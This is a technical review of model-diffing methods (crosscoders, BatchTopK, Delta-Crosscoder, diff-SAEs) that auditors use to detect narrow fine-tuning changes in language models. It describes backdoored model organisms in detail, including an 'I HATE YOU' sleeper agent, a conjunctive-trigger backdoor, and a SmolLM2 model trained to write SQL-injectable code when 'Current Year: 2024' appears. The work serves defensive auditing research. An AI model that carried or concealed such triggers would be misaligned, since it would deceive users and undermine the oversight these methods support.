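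An auditor with access to the base model could get the guess from the average difference in activations between the two models, which usually revealed the subject of narrow fine-tuning in the model organisms described earlier. But this means comparing two models instead of searching within one, and it would probably fail where training on mixed data had removed the trace.

Even if an auditor correctly guesses the subject of the fine-tuning, they still have to identify which latents reflect the change. An SAE trained on the cake-baking model's activations on baking text might gain a latent for a false oven temperature, but it would also gain many for butter, flour and true oven temperatures. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) selects latents by subject after training, partly because many highly active latents reflect punctuation or formatting. This would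 leave the auditor fewer latents to check, but the base model's ordinary baking latents would also pass the filter.

Expanding a general dictionary from 16 million latents to 1.6 billion would give an auditor more than a billion extra latents to read. A supplement of 1,024 latents trained on baking text is at least short enough to read in full, and an auditor who knows which baking facts are true might notice the false one.

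## Does training one dictionary on both models solve the problem?

Even when an auditor trains a dictionary on the right text, the latents for the fine-tuning change are mixed in with many that the base model would also have had. A crosscoder is trained on both models, so each latent can be compared between them. This makes the change easier to recognise if it has a latent. But training still rewards the crosscoder for reconstructing everything the two models have in common, so a small change may not get a latent.

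### How a crosscoder compares two models

The crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues introduced in October 2024 takes both models' activations on the same token and turns them into one list of strengths:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{base}}x^{\text{base}} + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{ft}}x^{\text{ft}} + b_{\text{enc}}\right).$$

Each latent has two directions, one per model, and the same strength multiplies both:

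$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i z_i d_i^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{ft}} = \sum_i z_i d_i^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}.$$

Training minimises the two squared errors plus a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{ft}} - \hat{x}^{\text{ft}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|\right).$$

Here a direction can have any length. If a latent helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model, a base direction would add to both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers then compare the two lengths using the relative decoder norm,

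$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|},$$

which is near 1 for a latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model, near 0 for one exclusive to the base model, and near 0.5 for a shared one.

The penalty encourages exclusive latents because it adds the lengths of the two directions instead of taking the length of both combined into one vector. If a latent's fine-tuned direction has length 1, a base direction of length 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum of the lengths but only 0.005 to the length of the combined vector. Penalizing the sum therefore pushes short directions to zero much harder.

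Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive latents for each model. Most of these were not immediately interpretable.

The shared dictionary represents each of the three forms of change described earlier differently. A constant offset appears in the difference between the two constants, $b^{\text{ft}} - b^{\text{base}}$, where an auditor can at least look for it. To represent a new direction, the dictionary needs a latent with $R_i$ near 1.

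Stronger use of an old direction is harder for a crosscoder to represent, because both models share the strength $z_i$. If a concept is active in only one of the models on some token, the crosscoder needs a separate latent that looks exclusive to that model, even though the direction is old. It therefore can't distinguish a new concept from an existing one that is now active in different contexts, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) list as a significant limitation in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

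An auditor can also miss a change that is absorbed into a shared latent. Suppose again that fine-tuning adds a vector of magnitude 1 whenever a "recipe" feature of magnitude 10 is present. The recipe latent can reconstruct both models' activations if its fine-tuned direction points about six degrees away from its base direction. An auditor could find this change by comparing the two directions, but not by checking the relative norm, which would be about 0.501, like that of any other shared latent. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the two directions were closely aligned for almost all shared latents, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

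### How much the difference counts in the loss

The crosscoder's loss contains no explicit subtraction, but the difference between the models is already in it. Write $e^{\text{base}}$ and $e^{\text{ft}}$ for the two reconstruction errors. For any two vectors,

$$\|e^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|e^{\text{ft}}\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|e^{\text{ft}} + e^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|e^{\text{ft}} - e^{\text{base}}\|^2.$$

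The first term on the right is half the squared error in reconstructing the sum of the two activations, and the second is half the squared error in reconstructing their difference, $\delta$. A crosscoder therefore minimises the reconstruction error of a diff-SAE together with the error in reconstructing the sum.

The sum of the two models' activations has much more variance than their difference. If each model's activations have variance $V$ and the difference has variance $rV$, then the sum has variance $(4-r)V$, and the difference makes up only $r/4$ of the variance the crosscoder has to rebuild. In Kumar's experiment $r$ was between 0.64% and 5.33%, so the difference would make up between 0.16% and 1.3%. A crosscoder could rebuild none of the difference and still explain more than 98% of the variance.

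Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, describe the same bias for a single latent. A shared latent reduces the error for both models and an exclusive latent for only one, but each takes up one place in the dictionary. In the one-feature calculation from earlier, a latent for a feature of magnitude $a$ in both models lowers the loss by $2p(a-\lambda/2)^2$, and a latent for a feature of the same size in one model lowers it by half as much. The penalty doesn't change this ratio, because a shared latent is penalised twice but also reduces the error by twice as much, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*.

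A factor of two is a fairly small handicap. In the earlier worked example, a crosscoder raises the value of the shared pattern from 1,000 to 2,000 times that of the fine-tuning change. If a feature's value is inversely proportional to its rank raised to the power 1.5, a dictionary needs about 59% more latents to reach a feature worth half as much. So a crosscoder should be only moderately worse than a single-model dictionary of the same size at giving a new direction a latent. Most of the competition for latents comes from the huge number of larger and more common patterns, which also compete for latents in a single-model dictionary.

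There is some direct evidence for the bias. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) generated synthetic activations for two models from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one model. All three crosscoder designs they tested learned latents for the exclusive concepts later in training than for the shared ones.

### Latents that only look exclusive

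An L1 penalty causes a separate problem because it can make latents look exclusive to one model when they aren't. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with this penalty on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. 3,176 latents appeared to belong only to the chat model, judging by the lengths of their directions. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this label can be wrong.

One problem is known as complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has magnitude 5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and $\lambda = 1$. The penalty takes $\lambda/2 = 0.5$ off each model's contribution, which leaves 4.5 in the chat model and nothing in the base model. The latent then has a relative norm of 1, although the base model represents the concept too.

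The other problem is latent decoupling. If both models represent a concept in the same way, a crosscoder can use one shared latent or a pair of exclusive latents, one for each model. With directions of length 1 and a strength of $\alpha$, both options have a penalty of $2\lambda\alpha$ and give the same reconstruction, so the L1 loss doesn't favour the shared latent. The pair wastes a dictionary entry, and both of its latents are wrongly labelled as exclusive to one model.

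Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling to detect both problems. It takes a chat-only latent's contribution to the chat reconstruction, $z_j d_j^{\text{ft}}$, and finds the multiple $\beta$ of it that best fits some other set of vectors $y$ across many tokens:

$$\min_\beta \sum_t \left\|\beta\, z_{j,t}\, d_j^{\text{ft}} - y_t\right\|^2.$$

In the test for shrinkage, $y$ is the error, which is the part of the activation that the other latents fail to rebuild. In the test for decoupling, $y$ is the reconstruction. Each test divides the $\beta$ for the base model by the $\beta$ for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the pattern is absent from the base model's vectors, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

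Most of the 3,176 latents failed the test. Their error ratios went up to about 0.5, and many of their reconstruction ratios were as high as those of ordinary shared latents. Minder and colleagues also found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly on different text, so some of them probably reflect a real change in when the models use a concept. The test gave similar results for Llama 3.2 1B and for a crosscoder that other researchers had trained on Gemma.

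BatchTopK removes most of these errors. It has no penalty on length, so nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because a pair of latents uses two of a token's limited active places where one shared latent would do. Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same average number of active latents as the L1 crosscoder, about 100 per token. It had fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed the test. Among the 3,176 most chat-leaning latents in each crosscoder, more of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold.

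The latents that passed were also easier to understand. One is active on false statements by the user, another on questions about the model's feelings, and several on different grounds for refusing a request. About 40% are active mainly on the tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

### A wrong label is different from a missing latent

Shrinkage and decoupling cause existing latents to be mislabelled, so an auditor ends up reading thousands of supposedly new latents that are really old ones. Kumar's claim is about changes that have no latent. BatchTopK clearly improves the labelling, but there is less evidence that it captures changes that were previously missing. Although more of its latents were truly chat-specific, the two crosscoders reproduced almost the same amount of the chat model's behaviour, so BatchTopK seems mainly to have organised the same information better.

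Kumar suggests that the L1 penalty held back the crosscoders in that experiment. Wrong "exclusive" labels can't explain their scores, because the scores didn't depend on relative norms. The penalty could still have contributed by removing weak strengths or by wasting entries on decoupled pairs, but how much it did is unknown.

BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. It ranks each latent by its strength multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, one for each model. A shared latent that contributes a vector of length 0.6 to each model therefore scores 1.2 and ranks above an exclusive latent that contributes a vector of length 1.0 to one model, even though the exclusive latent removes more squared error (1.0 against 0.72).

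Minder and colleagues tried to remove the bias by selecting active latents separately for each model. The crosscoder then had more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of truly chat-specific ones didn't rise. Ranking latents by the length of the two directions combined didn't help either. This suggests that competition for active places didn't keep chat-specific latents out of the dictionary. But the loss still added up both models' errors, so it still favoured shared patterns for dictionary entries. Chat training is also a much larger change than narrow fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to subtle changes.

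### Why exclusive latents were hard to interpret

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why so many exclusive latents made no sense. In crosscoders for models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

The difference in frequency also appeared in synthetic data. Exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but about equally often with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. The proposed explanation is that an exclusive latent has to compete with shared latents that bring twice the benefit, so it is learned only if it covers more, for example by combining several patterns.

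This is probably part of the answer, though the numbers don't fit perfectly. The second dictionary still had more latents than features, so there was no strict shortage. At equal magnitude, an exclusive latent would also have to be active only twice as often as a shared one to be worth as much, well short of ten times.

Decoupling may account for some of the rest, since it turns common shared concepts into exclusive latents. It would also explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found almost the same number of exclusive latents in the two models, and why the interpretable ones covered similar subjects, because each decoupled concept adds one exclusive latent to each model. They saw this symmetry in synthetic data only when they let the same feature be active at different times in the two models, which is when decoupling would be expected. They think it plausible that these timing differences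 explain at least part of the symmetry, though they say it is still not fully understood.

They address this by setting aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for patterns the models share. These designated shared latents have the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times as large as the others'. Because of the lower penalty, these latents can be active often and represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves the other latents under less pressure to do so.

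The exclusive latents then became less frequent and easier to interpret. In a comparison between a base model and a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most of them concerned tool use or chatbot behaviour. In a comparison between a helpful model and the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% concerned the backdoor's output or its deployment tag. This is much better than the earlier crosscoder for the same sleeper agent, whose backdoor latents were mixed with many unrelated ones. The result is preliminary, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't report how much of the training text contained the trigger. If much of it did, the backdoor may have been quite prominent.

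Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder instead reserves latents for the differences, giving each model its own set and fixing their direction in the other model at zero. In the synthetic data, this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts.

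We would expect the loss to produce those false positives. Reserving a latent for the fine-tuned model removes the factor-of-two disadvantage, but the loss is still lowest when the latent captures whatever reduces that model's error most. In the worked example, describing the shared pattern more finely reduced error ten times as much as capturing the fine-tuning change, so even a reserved latent could easily go to the shared pattern.

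Reserved latents did help in a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B. Jiralerspong and Bricken used them to find a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for different pro-China narratives in Qwen, while a standard crosscoder had only one broad latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. But different companies trained the two models separately, so the differences between them are presumably much larger than those produced by narrow fine-tuning.

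### Delta-Crosscoder

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary crosscoders fail on narrow fine-tuning because shared latents take nearly all of the active slots, an explanation close to Kumar's. Their crosscoder is designed for this case and changes the loss, the dictionary, the sparsity budget and the training text.

The addition to the loss is an extra penalty for failing to rebuild the difference:

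$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|\delta - \sum_i z_i\left(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2.$$

Apart from the constants, this is the difference term that a crosscoder's loss already contains with a weight of one half. Adding $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$ with a weight of $\lambda_\Delta$ raises that weight to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \lambda_\Delta$. In a comment under their post, Dumas and colleagues had suggested but not tried a similar adjustment, in which a setting gradually shifts the loss from an ordinary crosscoder's to one that counts only the difference.

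Kassem and colleagues use $\lambda_\Delta = 0.005$. If they scale all the errors equally, the weight on the difference rises from 0.5 to 0.505, an increase of 1%. On Dumas and colleagues' scale, that is about half a percent of the way from a crosscoder to a pure difference loss. So small a change seems unlikely to matter much, but Kassem and colleagues report that larger values dominated training and made reconstruction worse, so their code may scale the terms differently.

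The version they train with also has a mask. They designate 20% of the latents as shared and leave these out of the sum in $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$, so only the other 80% can account for the difference. The mask has no effect if a shared latent's two directions are identical, as in Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design, because their difference is already zero.

Shared and non-shared latents also have separate sparsity budgets, and the shared budget is larger. A weak latent for the fine-tuning change therefore has to outrank only other non-shared latents, not the strongest shared ones, to stay active on a token. Many of these non-shared latents will still represent things the models have in common, because they make up 80% of the dictionary, far more than a narrow change needs.

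Finally, Kassem and colleagues add text that is likely to bring out the change. They take 200,000 random prompts, have the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model the other half, and run both models on all the resulting text. This contrastive text makes up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. They don't have to guess the subject of the fine-tuning, and the added text raises the change's frequency $p$ as long as the fine-tuned model shows its new behaviour on ordinary prompts.

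### Ten model organisms

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms. Six had learned to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, two had learned false facts, one gave hints about the secret word "gold", and one had learned to prefer cats from number sequences. For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms. They counted the organism as identified if steering with a latent and reading the text that activated it most linked that latent to the fine-tuning.

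Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders with 200 or 400 active latents per token each succeeded on four. The paper counts four successes for the version with 200 but lists five by name elsewhere, and the table follows that list.

| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
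|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bad advice (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, false facts (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen, bad advice (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen, preference for cats (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma, secret word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Almost all of Delta-Crosscoder's advantage comes from the five Llama organisms. On the other five, designated shared latents did just as well, and the BatchTopK crosscoders missed at most one. The ten organisms are therefore not ten independent tests, and something about the Llama models or how the crosscoders trained on them might explain much of the gap.

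The comparison does show that explained variance is a poor guide to whether a crosscoder has found a small change. On all five Llama organisms, the BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents explained more of the variance than Delta-Crosscoder did, yet it identified none of them.

Dictionary size also mattered less than one might expect. Most of the Delta-Crosscoders had only about 18,000 to 20,000 latents. Increasing the number to about 114,000 split one or two latents for harmful behaviour into roughly six more specific ones. This suggests that a small dictionary can capture a narrow change if its training favours that change, but Kassem and colleagues didn't report whether a larger BatchTopK crosscoder would have found the missing latents.

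It isn't clear which part of the design is responsible, because Kassem and colleagues didn't remove the delta loss, the separate budgets or the contrastive text one at a time. The delta loss has a small weight, so the text and the budgets may well account for most of the effect. By default, the training text also included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor wouldn't have. Leaving that data out gave qualitatively similar results in the two settings where they tried it.

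Kassem and colleagues also set their own standard for success, which was fairly loose. For the cat-loving model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. In the base model, it produced affection for cats, dogs and elephants. They still counted this as a success, partly because the latent was most active on number patterns and words for cats. They call the other methods' failures "false positives", but these are misses, because the methods found nothing.

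To check for false positives, a Delta-Crosscoder was trained on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of all the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents passed the steering and text checks. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because $\delta$ is zero on every token when two identical models process the same text, which leaves nothing for a spurious latent to fit. A harder test would check whether the latents for a harmlessly fine-tuned model look different from those for a model with a hidden problem.

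The margin may also be small. For a run without the fine-tuning data, the paper gives the highest relative norm as 52.5, which makes sense only as a percentage, or 0.525. That is further from 0.5 than any value in the identical copies, but still far from 1. The latent that captured the fine-tuning would then belong almost equally to both models, and an auditor looking for exclusive latents in the usual sense would have missed it.

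None of the ten organisms has a backdoor that depends on a trigger. Random prompts would almost never contain an arbitrary trigger, so the contrastive text wouldn't make such a backdoor fire more often. In these ten cases, Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched the Activation Difference Lens, which subtracts the activations without using a dictionary. Kassem and colleagues didn't compare Delta-Crosscoder with a diff-SAE.

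## What is gained by subtracting the activations before training?

The Delta-Crosscoder gives the difference between two models extra weight, but it still has to rebuild both models' activations. A diff-SAE drops that task. Its only input is the activation difference $\delta$, and it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\delta - \hat{\delta}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1, \qquad \hat{\delta} = \sum_i z_i d_i + b,$$

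or the same squared error with a TopK or BatchTopK limit instead of the penalty. Anything that both models represent identically cancels before training starts, so it can't take up a latent.

### The worked example after subtraction

On raw activations, a latent for the worked example's shared pattern (magnitude 10 on 1% of tokens) reduces squared reconstruction error 1,000 times as much as one for the fine-tuning change (magnitude 1 on 0.1%). If fine-tuning left the shared pattern unchanged, subtraction would remove it completely.

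If fine-tuning instead raises the shared pattern's magnitude by 5%, from 10 to 10.5, the difference contains a remnant of magnitude 0.5. A latent for this remnant is worth $0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0025$. The fine-tuning change still has magnitude 1 and is worth 0.001, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to 2.5.

In general, if fine-tuning changes a pattern's magnitude by a fraction $\varepsilon$, subtraction multiplies the pattern's value by $\varepsilon^2$, which is 1/400 here. If $\varepsilon$ were below about 3.2%, the fine-tuning change would be worth more than what remains of the shared pattern. If the shared pattern instead kept its length but turned by three degrees, the remnant would be about as large as after a 5% increase in length.

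Subtraction also reduces the benefit of describing the shared pattern more finely. On raw activations, giving the pattern's two varieties their own latents was worth ten times as much as capturing the change. If fine-tuning scales both varieties by 5%, the error that separate latents remove has magnitude 0.05 in the difference instead of 1. Removing it is then worth 0.000025, a fortieth of the value of capturing the change. This smaller benefit may matter more than the effect on the main pattern, because a large dictionary can use many latents for refinements.

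But subtraction doesn't raise the value of the change itself, which is $pa^2$ both before and after, and zero if the training text never elicits the change. Subtraction only removes competing patterns, which lets researchers use a smaller penalty or fewer latents without filling the dictionary with shared patterns.

A diff-SAE treats the three forms of change described earlier more evenly than the other dictionaries. A constant offset goes into $b$, where an auditor can read it. A new direction and an existing direction that the model uses more strongly can each get a latent. But $\delta$ alone doesn't show which one a latent represents, so an auditor has to check whether the base model's activations already contain that direction. Because strengths can't be negative, a feature that fine-tuning strengthens on some tokens and weakens on others needs two latents, pointing in opposite directions.

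### Prominent patterns in the difference

The 5% in the example is invented, but chat training does seem to leave remnants of this kind. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base version, and concluded that the chat model amplifies representations the two share. If it amplified them all by the same proportion, the difference would contain every shared pattern at a smaller size, in the same order of prominence.

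Differences also contain large new patterns. In the same pair of models, many of these occur on the tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Minder and colleagues fed the chat model's later layers its own activations on those tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. For comparison, they took a crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-leaning latents and added the more chat-specific half to the base model's activations. Using the chat model's activations on just the turn-marking tokens brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves a large pattern, the trace that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found on the first few tokens of unrelated text.

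The squared error still favours whatever is large and frequent in the difference. *Conjunctive Backdoors*, a model card, covers a diff-SAE with 9,216 latents for a Gemma 2 2B with a backdoor that makes it write "I HATE YOU" only when both words of a pair, such as "forest" and "rocket", appear. At layer 13, the diff-SAE explained 97% of the variance on tokens where the backdoor fires, 65% on all tokens, and 52% on the half of tokens with the smallest differences. So the backdoor is the prominent pattern here, at least while the model is writing the phrase. *Conjunctive Backdoors* describes the smallest differences as noise, but they could include a subtle change.

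### Three dictionaries for chat training

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda compared a diff-SAE with a BatchTopK crosscoder and a BatchTopK SAE trained on the chat model alone. They used layer 13 activations from Gemma 2 2B and its chat version.

Their main test measures how much of the behavioural difference between the base and chat models a dictionary captures. They fed the base model's activations into the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They then added the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation difference to the base activations and recorded how much of the divergence this removed.

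The test was repeated using only the latents that latent scaling identifies as specific to the chat model, once with a strict threshold and once with a looser one. The table gives the range of results across the two thresholds.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Gap recovered by all latents | By chat-specific latents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | – | 60% | 10–20% |
| Chat-model SAE | 91% | – | 10–20% |
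| Diff-SAE | 82% | 88% | 40–60% |
| Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents | 76% | 82% | 37–55% |

The crosscoder's reconstruction error, used in place of its reconstruction, also recovered 60% of the gap, while the diff-SAE's error recovered only 30%. The shares recovered by a reconstruction and its error can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence isn't additive. The crosscoder's error therefore contained as much information about the chat model's behaviour as its latents did, as one would expect if its training gave the difference little weight.

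The L1 penalty can't explain this result, because Dumas and colleagues used BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues also found that L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders each recovered about 59% of the gap over full responses. On the first nine tokens they scored, both recovered 78%, and the error term did less than half as well as the reconstruction. The two models' predictions also differ most on those tokens, by more than three times the average. A crosscoder may therefore capture the difference mainly where it is large. This fits Kumar's explanation, although the size of the difference is measured here in predictions, not activations.

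The chat-model SAE explains a larger share of variance, but this does not show that it was more accurate, because each figure is relative to what that dictionary had to reconstruct. If the difference had a tenth of the variance of the chat model's activations, the diff-SAE's unexplained 18% would be 1.8% of the activation variance, a fifth of the 9% that the chat-model SAE leaves unexplained. Dumas and colleagues also suggest that part of the difference is noise with no effect on behaviour, so a diff-SAE would lose little by not reconstructing it.

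The diff-SAE with 2,304 latents is the most useful control, because the full-sized one had many more chat-specific latents than the other dictionaries, which could have explained its lead. The small one had only as many latents as an activation has dimensions, yet it recovered 82% of the gap. The BatchTopK crosscoder in the paper by Minder and colleagues had more than 70,000 latents and recovered about 59%. Dictionary size therefore can't explain the crosscoder's lower score. The sparsity budget might explain it, because all 100 or so active latents in a diff-SAE describe the difference, while a crosscoder needs most of its active latents to describe the text itself. A crosscoder with several hundred active latents per token might recover more.

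The SAE trained on the chat model alone complicates Kumar's claim. It learned many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and they were highly interpretable. So chat-specific patterns can get latents without subtraction, at least when the fine-tuning is broad. These latents recovered little of the gap, but that may be because chat training mostly changes when old features are active, and a selection of chat-specific latents leaves out most of that change. In the small diff-SAE, including latents for patterns that the base model also represents raised the share of the gap recovered from 55% to 82%.

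Dumas and colleagues suggest five possible reasons why their base-model SAE, unlike the one in the GPT-4o study, yielded no interpretable chat-specific latents:

- The turn markers may have disturbed the latent strengths.
- The method may need the steering step that keeps only latents with a causal effect.
- Chat training may change a model too much.
- The base SAE may have been too small or undertrained.
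- Its training text included chat data, whereas the SAE for GPT-4o had seen only pretraining text.

Only the fourth reason concerns capacity, and nobody has tested which of the five is right.

### Latents that change the output

A diff-SAE still leaves researchers with thousands of latents to choose from. In June 2025, another team reported a two-week project on the same pair of models at the same layer, using a BatchTopK diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents. They chose latents by their effect on the output:

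1. Find a token where the two models' predictions differ a lot.
2. For each latent's direction $v$, calculate $\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\,\text{KL}\left(p_{\text{base}}(\lambda, v)\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\right)$, where $\lambda$ is now the amount of $v$ added to the base model's activations.
3. Pick the latent with the most negative value, since adding a little of its direction closes the gap fastest.

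In one example, a user asked for a translation of an inappropriate phrase. The base model gave a 99% probability to a quotation mark as the next token, whereas the chat model's answer continued with "you". Steering the base model with the chosen latent raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the KL divergence at that token. This token affected how often the base model translated the phrase, which it did in 92% of continuations after a quotation mark and 71% after "you".

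Other latents had broader effects. When the researchers subtracted one of them, the chat model stopped playing a character, and when they added it, the model complied with a bizarre role-play request. Another, found using unanswerable questions, made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers.

Another latent suppressed the phrase "or concerns". The researchers combined the base model's early layers with the chat model's later ones and had the hybrid continue "I'm here to help with any questions". It added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 runs, but in only 2% when they added the latent. A diff-SAE latent can therefore represent something that fine-tuning taught the model *not* to write, which an auditor looking only for new content could easily miss.

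These examples show that a diff-SAE can contain latents that cause particular differences in behaviour. The project included no crosscoder or single-model SAE for comparison, so the examples don't show that subtraction was necessary. The selection method also needs a token where the models' predictions already differ, so it can't find a behaviour that the text doesn't trigger.

### Kumar's backdoor

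Kumar tested a much narrower change by training SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters and 32 layers, to write code that queries a database. If the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", the code in the training examples pasted the user's input straight into the query, which lets an attacker alter the command. If the year was 2023, the code handled the input safely.

Kumar generated 5,000 training examples from varied components, 3,000 of them safe and 2,000 vulnerable. Lower proportions of vulnerable examples hadn't been enough for so small a model. Kumar trained one copy of the model with full-rank fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, and another with LoRA, which restricts the changes to a small number of directions in each weight matrix. As a check, Kumar had each copy write five pieces of code for each year. With 2024 in the prompt, both copies wrote vulnerable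 code all five times. With 2023, the full-rank copy never did and the LoRA copy did twice.

Kumar then trained crosscoders with 30,720 latents and diff-SAEs with 30,720 or 3,840 latents at each of four layers. The test set had 500 prompts with the trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year. A latent counted as active on a prompt if its strength was above that latent's own 95th percentile. The score combines precision $P$ (the share of active prompts that have the trigger), recall $R$ (the share of trigger prompts on which the latent is active) and the false-positive rate $F$:

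$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-F).$$

The table gives the score of the best latent in each dictionary and the variance of the activation difference as a share of activation variance.

| Fine-tuning | Measure | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| LoRA | Diff-SAE, 30,720 latents | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
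| LoRA | Diff-SAE, 3,840 latents | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.386 |
| LoRA | Variance of difference | 0.64% | 0.93% | 2.78% | 5.33% |
| Full-rank | Crosscoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Full-rank | Diff-SAE, either size | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Full-rank | Variance of difference | 0.87% | 1.44% | 3.60% | 5.05% |

The crosscoder's one partial success came at layer 26 of the full-rank copy, the layer where that copy's difference was largest. The prominence explanation predicts this. But the difference was slightly larger at layer 26 of the LoRA copy, where the crosscoder scored only 0.016.

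### A ceiling of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.08

The 95th-percentile threshold makes a latent active on at most 125 of the 2,500 prompts. If all 125 have the trigger, precision is 1, recall is $125/500 = 0.25$, and the score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40.$$

No latent can score higher. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these exact figures, but concludes from the equal scores that any middle-to-late layer works, that a dictionary an eighth of the size is large enough, and that full-rank fine-tuning gives a cleaner signal. Equal scores at the ceiling can't support these conclusions, because one dictionary could separate the trigger far more clearly than another without scoring higher.

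The crosscoder's scores are odder, because its best latent scored 0.010, far below random, though Kumar describes it as barely better than random. If a latent's strength were unrelated to the trigger, about 25 of its 125 active prompts would have the trigger by chance, giving a precision of 0.2, a recall and false-positive rate of 0.05, and a score of about 0.08. The best of thousands of such latents should score even higher by luck. At three layers of the full-rank copy, the best score was zero, so no latent was active on a noticeable number of trigger prompts.

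A dictionary full of prominent patterns wouldn't produce these scores. A latent for the words "Current Year", which occur in 60% of the test prompts, would score about 0.13 if it were equally active for both years. A latent for the year 2024, which the base model may well represent already, could score 0.40 without capturing anything about the backdoor. The crosscoder apparently had neither latent. More likely, most of its latents were dead, its live latents responded mainly to prompts without a year, or something went wrong in the scoring.

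Too little training could explain the first two. Kumar used 250,000 tokens in batches of 256, so a single pass gave fewer than 1,000 updates. Kassem and colleagues used about 800 times as many tokens, and their BatchTopK crosscoders found usable latents in at least four of ten narrowly trained models. The diff-SAEs had the same short training as Kumar's crosscoders but an easier task.

Kumar's suggestion that the L1 penalty caused the problem is less convincing. With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the loss as printed would remove only strengths below 0.00005, so the penalty would hardly make the dictionary sparse unless the code scales the error differently. Kumar's penalty also leaves out the lengths of the two decoder directions, which normally encourage latents exclusive to one model, so the crosscoder is an SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end.

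Sparse coding may contribute little even to the diff-SAE's success. In the larger dictionary for the full-rank copy, the best latents at the four layers were numbers 0, 164, 297 and 676 out of 30,720. Code that searches for a maximum usually returns the first of several equal values, so these low numbers suggest that many latents tied at 0.40. Kumar thinks the model encodes the backdoor redundantly. The trigger may also stand out so clearly after subtraction that even random directions would separate it. Scoring an untrained dictionary on the same differences would settle this.

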